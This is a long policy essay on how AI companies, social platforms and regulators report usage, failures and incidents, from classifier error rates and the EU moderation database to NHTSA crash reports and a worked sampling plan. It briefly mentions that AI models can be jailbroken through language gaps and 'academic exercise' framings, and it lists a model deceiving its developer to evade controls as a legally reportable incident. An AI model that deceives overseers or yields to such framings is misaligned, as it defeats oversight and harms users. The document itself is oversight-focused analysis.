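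The country comparisons in that edition left out countries with fewer than 200 conversations in a sample of about a million, and states with fewer than 100. A country therefore needed at least 0.02% of Claude's use to appear, which tends to exclude small and poor countries. Rare kinds of conversation can disappear too. If signs of psychosis were as common in Claude conversations as in ChatGPT messages, a sample of a million would contain about 100 such conversations. These might be spread across groups labeled as religion, surveillance or sleep, with no group name mentioning psychosis. A larger sample would fix the exclusion of countries, but finding a rare harm requires searching for it specifically.

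*How People Use ChatGPT* classifies about a million messages by topic and by whether they were for work. It excludes users who gave their age as under 18, the group many parents and regulators worry about most. When the researchers linked some users to records of their jobs and education, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 people. Microsoft's December 2025 report on 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot gives topics by device, month and time of day.

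These reports use different denominators, so comparing them is risky. Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional support, advice or companionship in June 2025. OpenAI's researchers put 1.9% of ChatGPT messages under relationships and personal reflection. One long conversation counts once in Anthropic's figure and may count 50 times in OpenAI's. The categories also differ.

None of the three reports shows how often the answers were wrong. A country can have a high usage rate because the model works well there or because people have few alternatives. Still, the reports show that a company can sort a million conversations by topic and place without publishing anybody's words, and it could use the same methods to report failures.

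### Misuse reports

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports on people they caught abusing their models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Such accounts help other companies recognise the same methods. But investigators choose the cases, usually because they are new or serious, and nobody knows how many similar ones went unnoticed. If a report describes more cases than the last one, misuse may have increased, or the company may have hired more investigators.

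Partnership on AI, a non-profit, similarly found in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that AI companies report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. A company could estimate that prevalence by checking a weighted sample of conversations, as platforms can to measure recall.

### How outsiders rate the companies

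The most widely cited assessment is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives each developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year.

That comparison has the same weakness as the one for the chatbot whose mix of languages changed. The 2024 average covered 14 developers and the 2025 average covered 13, but only nine were in both. Those nine averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points instead of 17. The rest of the fall comes from the change in which developers were scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and the top scorer of 2024, with 85 points, was no longer included.

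Even the six points don't measure only a change in behaviour, because the questions changed too. Of the 100 items in the 2025 index, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. Two other changes are better signs of a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used in training in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

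The index has separate scores for information on usage and on impact:

| Company | Usage data | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% |
| AI21 Labs | 20% | 71% |
| Midjourney | 20% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% |
| Amazon | 20% | 0% |
| Google | 0% | 29% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% |
| Mistral | 0% | 14% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% |

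The average usage score is 25%, but few companies scored close to that. Six scored zero, and without the two highest scorers, IBM and Writer, the average would be about 13%. Both sell mainly to businesses and have told the researchers that they lack key information about how their customers use the models. They can score well by disclosing what they have, even though they may have less information than OpenAI or Google.

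"Impact" is also narrower here than the word suggests. The seven items cover topics such as which products use a model, how many people use those products, and whether the company has assessed the benefits. A company could earn every point without disclosing how many people its model had harmed. The timing also matters because companies finished responding to their scores in September 2025, before OpenAI published its figures on distress.

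*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 sources of evaluations published after release, looking for tests of bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar effects. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and the environment. Outside researchers covered bias and unequal performance better. But they can only test a model with their own prompts and can't see which real users it fails, so their work doesn't replace a breakdown of live traffic.

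Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 companies for its April 2026 report. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know the prevalence of harms, serious incidents or wider social effects. That judgment, made six months after OpenAI's post, is fair because one company's estimate of how many users are in distress doesn't measure how many replies were harmful.

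Partnership on AI's own ratings are coarse. It grades the leading companies as one group and "the rest of the field" as another, and its summary page calls the second group's progress on usage information "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. Its earlier guidance, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, is more useful to someone drafting a report. It suggests reporting usage by geography, sector and use case, as well as total chat time. Chat-time figures could help show whether harm is concentrated among heavy users.

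### The case for coarse figures

Privacy is the most familiar reason to publish only a total, but it is a weak one for a company as large as OpenAI. In a country with 10 million weekly ChatGPT users, a rate of 0.15% would be 15,000 people. Even if OpenAI only published groups with at least 100 affected people, at that rate it could report on any country with at least about 67,000 weekly users. Partnership on AI found that companies hosting their own services can study how and why people use their models without compromising privacy, and the Economic Index is a working example. Reporting by age is harder than reporting by country, because a company has to ask for users' ages or guess them from behaviour, but usually has a reasonable idea of where users connect from.

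Uncertainty about the classifiers is a much better argument. OpenAI compares its problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The effect on a published rate can be large:

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.07% of users and has a recall of 80%. The true share of users it should flag is about 0.05% if its false positive rate is 0.03%, but only about 0.01% if that rate is 0.06%. A difference of three users in 10,000, too small to notice in most tests, changes the estimate fourfold. OpenAI doesn't publish its classifiers' precision or recall, or state whether it corrected its rates for their errors.

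Breaking results down by group can make classifier errors more misleading. A classifier developed mainly on English may misread idioms in Hindi or Polish, so two languages could show different rates of distress only because the classifier makes different errors in each. Heavy users are also more likely to be flagged by mistake because they send more messages. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, someone who sends 26 messages a week has about a 0.03% chance of a false flag that week, and someone who sends 500 has a 0.5% chance, more than three times the published rate for suicidal planning.

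A company can deal with this by having people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations in each group. OpenAI is unusually well placed to do so because it works with nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Some uncertainty would remain, since those who rated its model's replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. But OpenAI already publishes worldwide rates, with a warning, from classifiers it describes as imperfect. It could do the same for its ten largest languages once it had checked the classifier in each.

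Commercial secrecy explains some gaps, because competitors would like to know how many customers a company has in each country and what they pay for. A failure rate reveals much less. If a company ran its classifier on the same number of randomly chosen users in every country, neither the rate nor its margin of error would show how many users it had in each. About 64,000 users per country would be enough to measure a rate of 0.15% to within 0.03 percentage points. The transparency scores also suggest that secrecy is partly a choice, since Anthropic scored 60% for usage data and Google, a direct competitor, scored zero.

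The worry about helping attackers applies mainly to tests of harmful requests, where a table showing that a model refuses 99% of them in French and 80% in Hindi would reveal which language to try. Determined attackers can already find this out by translating a few dozen prompts, but a parent or a school in India can't be expected to do that. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 already contains hints at least as useful to attackers. It identifies illegal drugs as a weak area and reports that the model was slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona if the user called it an academic exercise. If Anthropic can safely publish that, it can probably publish refusal rates for seven languages, after a delay if it needs to fix a serious weakness first.

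The security argument is even weaker for OpenAI's figures on distress. A Brazilian health ministry could use the rate of suicidal planning among Brazilian users to plan crisis services, and nobody needs that rate to get around a safeguard.

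## Choosing the level of detail an overseer can use

Once a regulator, hospital board or large customer has persuaded a company to publish more than a total, it has to decide how much detail to ask for. Too little detail hides failures, but an overseer can also end up with more records than anyone can read, or with records that leave out the facts that matter. Existing laws require anything from anonymised yearly totals to a separate record of every decision, and some have been in force long enough to show what overseers can do with the information.

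### Four tests for a reporting unit

The following tests are a proposal and don't come from any law or standard. A reporting unit is worth requiring if:

1. someone can act on the figure;
2. there are enough cases to read it;
3. every reporter defines it alike;
4. someone can check it against records.

Under the first test, the overseer should be able to name someone who would act differently if the rate were 25% instead of 5%. The second test depends on sample size. The third matters whenever readers will compare companies or years. The fourth requires the company to keep the underlying cases and let someone outside the reporting team see them.

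Meta's overturn rate of 24.7% for Maltese passes the first test because Meta could hire a second Maltese reviewer. Nobody can apply the second test, since Meta didn't publish the number of removals. The rate fails the third because each platform chose its own indicator at the time, and it fails the fourth because outsiders couldn't see the removed posts. Meta should keep the Maltese row, and it could publish the number of removals, use a common definition and let an auditor check a sample.

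### 630 million moderation decisions

When a platform removes or restricts a post in the EU, it must send the user a statement of reasons and file a copy in a public database run by the European Commission. Trujillo and colleagues report that the eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day.

Each statement gives facts such as the date, the type of restriction, the rule the platform applied and whether software was involved. The database has a very large number of these statements, but none includes what an overseer would need most, which is the post or a link to it. As a result, nobody can use the database to judge whether a decision was right.

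The same platforms also publish the half-yearly summary reports described earlier. Both sources should agree on how many actions a platform took on its own initiative against content that broke its terms:

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the summary report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
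| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| YouTube (ads) | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

YouTube's summary figure is more than 170 times its database figure for user content, but the two are within 2% for ads, so YouTube can evidently report consistently to both. Trujillo and colleagues could not establish which source is right. The platforms may have made mistakes, interpreted the rules differently or counted different things.

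Outsiders can test what platforms say about automation by comparing their summary reports with their database records. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but labelled none of their database records as fully automated, a discrepancy that a reader with only one of the two sources would miss. X labelled almost all of its records as handled without automation on the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

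Each source also supplies something the other lacks. The summary reports give accuracy, precision and recall, sometimes by language. The database lets outsiders group decisions in new ways, such as by day. It showed that TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and that X typically filed a statement a month after the decision.

Sometimes one source helps explain the other. The database contains 1.76 million Snapchat decisions that followed notices of illegal content, while Snapchat's summary lists 2,961. Snapchat had stopped counting in-app reports as notices in its summaries, but it may have kept labelling the resulting decisions as notice-based in the database. That wouldn't explain its own-initiative figures, because the database holds only 2.45 million Snapchat decisions of all kinds. Comparing the two sources can't reveal actions that a platform leaves out of both.

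### What researchers have done with the database

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, analysed 439 million statements from the database's first four months and found that platforms applied 99% of decisions uniformly across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported much variation by country. Decisions were usually faster when software had detected the content. In France, where people detected more of the content, TikTok's median delay was over 30 days.

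They also wanted to know how automation varied with language, but couldn't find out because none of the eight platforms recorded the language of the content, which the law doesn't require. So the database can show that a platform treats Finland and Portugal alike, but not whether its software makes more mistakes in Finnish than in Portuguese.

Several research teams noticed that X's early records described all moderation as manual, although X's own reports mentioned automated tools. Papaevangelou and Votta suggest that the Commission could use this contradiction in its proceedings against X. The database has therefore been useful for checking whether platforms report consistently, but not for finding wrongful removals.

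Adding more rows wouldn't change that. A regulator would learn more about accuracy from the small random samples suggested earlier, in which fluent speakers check the removed posts, than from 630 million statements that don't include the posts.

### Crash reports that led to recalls

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes one by one since 2021. Its standing order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will file about 9,600 reports a year, or about 38 per working day, which is few enough for people to read.

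The best evidence that these records help comes from Avride, a company with about 200 self-driving cars. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after reports of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Investigators watched video of each crash. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes how the cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects. Avride announced a recall in August.

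A national total would have hidden this problem. Avride's 16 crashes occurred over roughly five months, and NHTSA expects about 2,260 automated-vehicle crash reports in that length of time, so Avride's would be 0.7% of the total. A table by company would have shown Avride's 16 crashes but not what they had in common.

Separate records also let overseers settle disagreements about a count. Avride's recall notice (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, 2026) counts 21 incidents behind the investigation. NHTSA's opening document lists 18 report numbers, three of which are versions of the same report, so anyone can confirm that it covers 16 crashes.

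It's harder to credit the reports for an earlier Waymo recall. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because of collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. But according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company was already working on the problem when the investigation began and had updated every car by December 2024. The investigation produced a public account of the defect, but Waymo might have fixed the defect without it.

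### What the crash order leaves out

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Avride said its incidents had become less frequent relative to mileage, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, but the public can't check that from the crash reports. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says the order wasn't designed for comparing companies. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

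That is a reasonable choice for an agency looking for defects, because an investigator can act on a single crash. A city choosing between two robotaxi companies needs crash rates. Companies could make these possible by reporting one mileage figure per city each quarter, which would probably add little to the two hours that NHTSA allows for each crash report.

Even with mileage data, comparing crash counts between driver-assistance systems would be risky. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that hears about them only from customers. The first manufacturer is more likely to learn of a crash, even though both use the same definition, so a company could lower its count by collecting less data.

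NHTSA narrowed the order, effective June 2025. If another vehicle hits a self-driving car and causes less than about $1,000 of damage, the company usually no longer has to report it unless the crash is serious in some other way. Companies also don't have to file monthly reports when they have nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that complying now takes companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. As a result of the change, the records may no longer reveal a car that brakes for no reason and often gets bumped from behind. Counts from before and after the change also aren't comparable.

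The order also misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. As described earlier, a video showed Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one incident and no crashes. The agency judged that there had probably been other incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. According to Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a bus could determine that it was in the way and drive on.

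In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished the update in November 2025. This count alone doesn't show that the fix failed. Waymo's fleet grew from about 2,000 cars in October 2025, by NHTSA's estimate, to 4,488 by late November 2026, so its cars probably met many more buses. More people were also looking for violations after the first video. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the share of encounters with stopped buses in which a car broke the law, before and after the update.

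Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that two more recalls that month covered Waymo's 4,488 cars. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo reported no collisions from the first problem, which became public after California barred its cars from freeways.

NHTSA has declined to require reports of all near misses because of the reporting burden. A short list of specific violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane, would be easier to define and less work to report.

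### Redacted and late records

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. For about a year Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles that redacted every narrative. It released all 17 in May 2026, according to Electrek.

With the narratives, readers could better judge who was responsible for the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving in at least two of them. One operator had driven a car over a kerb and into a metal fence. A reader who saw only the other fields would probably have blamed the software. Electrek judged that most of the 17 crashes were not the automated system's fault, so the redactions had also hidden information favourable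 to Tesla.

Case records are useful only if they are complete and arrive on time. In August 2025 NHTSA began an audit of Tesla because the company had filed many reports months after the crashes. The next month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 100 reports that raised concerns about delay. NHTSA also asked Tesla to search its customer complaints and warranty claims for crashes it had never reported. An overseer who receives only a total cannot check report dates or look for individual crashes in other records.

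### Incident duties in California, Europe and American medicine

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to the European database. Developers of the most powerful AI models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents each year.

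The EU's AI Act and American rules on medical devices also require incident reports, but differ in what they make public:

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most powerful models | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Manufacturers and hospitals |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days for high-risk systems | 30 days for manufacturers |
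| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary | The Act requires no publication of incident reports | Individual reports, with redactions |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; first summary due from January 2027 | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025; negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028 | In force |

Aggregation works poorly for incident reports under SB 53. If the first summary lists five incidents, readers won't know whether one company had all five or five companies had one each. Because only a few companies build the models SB 53 covers, readers could identify them even from a table without names. The office writing the summary could still group incidents by type and state how many were found by the developers themselves and how many were found another way.

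A legislator could do more with a short account of each incident than with a total. When incidents are rare and serious, a single one can justify action. For example, NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school.

Medical device reporting, though outside AI, shows what happens when summaries replace case reports. For years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers file summaries of familiar problems, which didn't appear in its public database. In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had been reported this way since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database had 84 reports of harm, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The public count badly misled any surgeon who used it to compare staplers. The FDA ended the programme and released the old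 data.

Incident reports have not yet revealed much about medical AI. Boris Babic and colleagues found fewer than 1,000 reports for more than 800 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023, and nearly all concerned a handful of products. The devices may be safe, or their errors may go unrecognised. If a model misses 10% of cancers in one group and 5% in another, each missed cancer still looks like an ordinary mistake. Likewise, a single rejection by a discriminatory hiring tool looks like any other rejection. Incident reports suit failures that are obvious when they happen, but overseers need rates by group to find failures like these.

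### Giving different readers different levels of detail

A company can give different audiences different levels of detail. Under tiered access, the public gets totals and the main breakdowns, the regulator can demand individual cases, and approved researchers can study sensitive records under conditions that protect the people in them.

For Maltese posts, the public could see the error rate and the number of removals. If the rate looked high, the regulator could ask for the removed posts and the platform's reasons. A university team with Maltese speakers could then label a random sample and publish the result without revealing anyone's post.

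The EU's Digital Services Act has all three tiers. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes the rules for researchers. Researchers apply to a national regulator, must belong to a research institution and must publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves them, they can request internal data for research on serious risks. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025, after a pilot project led by the European Research Council.

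The early results are more about researchers' access to data than about harm. An older part of the scheme lets researchers collect a platform's public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Studies based on internal data will take longer, because a team has to get approval, negotiate the format and then do the research.

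Tiered access can also shut out people who have good reason to see the data. NHTSA can't share confidential parts of crash reports with state governments, although states decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. In Britain, the Home Office knew about the bias in the police's face-search software for 21 months before the public did. Anyone who restricts a figure should therefore state publicly that it exists, who holds it and when the holder will review whether to release it.

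### Cost, gaming, privacy and staff

Companies object that detailed reporting is too burdensome. NHTSA's estimate works out to about 175 hours a year per company covered by its order, which is small for a car manufacturer but could matter to a start-up. In other fields, most of the work is having people judge whether the system was right. An overseer can reduce this work by asking for a random sample instead of every case, and by exempting small firms from breakdowns they can't provide.

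A more serious objection is that companies can game the reporting. If a company knows that a regulator will check 24 languages, it can improve those and neglect others, such as Catalan. It can also influence what counts, since under NHTSA's order the company itself estimates whether damage will exceed $1,000. A regulator can respond by choosing a few additional groups after the reporting period ends, so that the company can't know in advance which groups to favour. This works only if the company has kept the records needed to report on those groups.

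Those records create a privacy risk even when the published groups are large. NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number from its public files. Chat records need stronger protection because the text can identify someone. A company could keep the reviewer's verdict and the group labels for several years, and delete the conversation once auditors can no longer ask for it.

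Some regulators have too few staff to use the data they receive. A regulator that relies mainly on complaints, as New York City did with its law on hiring software, gains little from millions of extra records. It would do better to require each company to compare its figures with thresholds set in advance, investigate any breach and publish its findings. The regulator's staff could then concentrate on the breaches and on a few random checks of companies that reported none.

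### A worked specification

Suppose a company supplies an AI assistant to 40 business customers, whose users write in 24 languages and fall into four age bands. A regulator wants to know how often the assistant gives a seriously wrong answer.

An overseer might first ask for a rate for every combination, which makes 24 × 40 × 4 = 3,840 cells. If the company can afford to have people review 100,000 conversations and spreads them evenly, each cell gets about 26. If the true failure rate were 5% everywhere, about 150 cells would still show a rate of 15% or more by chance, and about 1,000 would show no failures.

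The same 100,000 conversations are plenty if the company publishes each split alone:

| Published split | Rates | Conversations behind each | Likely range of the true rate if about 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 24 | 4,167 | 4.4% to 5.7% |
| Customer | 40 | 2,500 | 4.2% to 5.9% |
| Age band | 4 | 25,000 | 4.7% to 5.3% |
| Every combination | 3,840 | 26 | about 1% to 19% |

At three minutes each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year. A company that could review only 10,000 conversations would still have about 417 per language and 250 per customer. Because the sample overrepresents small groups, the company has to reweight the results to match its actual traffic, which widens the ranges somewhat.

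The regulator also requires the company to further split any row whose published rate is at least twice the overall rate, and to report what it finds. Because each row contains thousands of conversations, chance alone will almost never trigger this requirement.

Suppose the assistant fails 40% of the time for Maltese speakers over 65, whichever customer they use, and 5% of the time for everyone else. In the evenly spread sample, the overall rate is 5.4%, so the threshold is 10.7%. The rate for users over 65 is 6.5%, below the threshold, but the rate for Maltese speakers is 13.8%. Because the company has kept the records, it can divide the Maltese conversations by age without reviewing any new ones. About 1,040 of them are from people over 65, which is more than enough to find the problem.

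A failure confined to a single cell would not be visible in the published table. If only one customer's Maltese-speaking users over 65 had the 40% failure rate, the rate for Maltese would be 5.2%. The company can look for such cases privately by flagging any cell with at least eight failures in 26 conversations. If every cell's true rate were 5%, the chance of any false alarm across the 3,840 cells would be about 10%. The check would catch a cell with a true rate of 40% about 88% of the time, but it would miss most cells with a true rate of 15%.

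The company should then review another 100 conversations from each flagged cell, or all of them if there are fewer. It can publish how many cells it flagged, how many it confirmed in the new reviews and what it changed, without naming the customer. The regulator would receive the customer's name and could ask to see the conversations.
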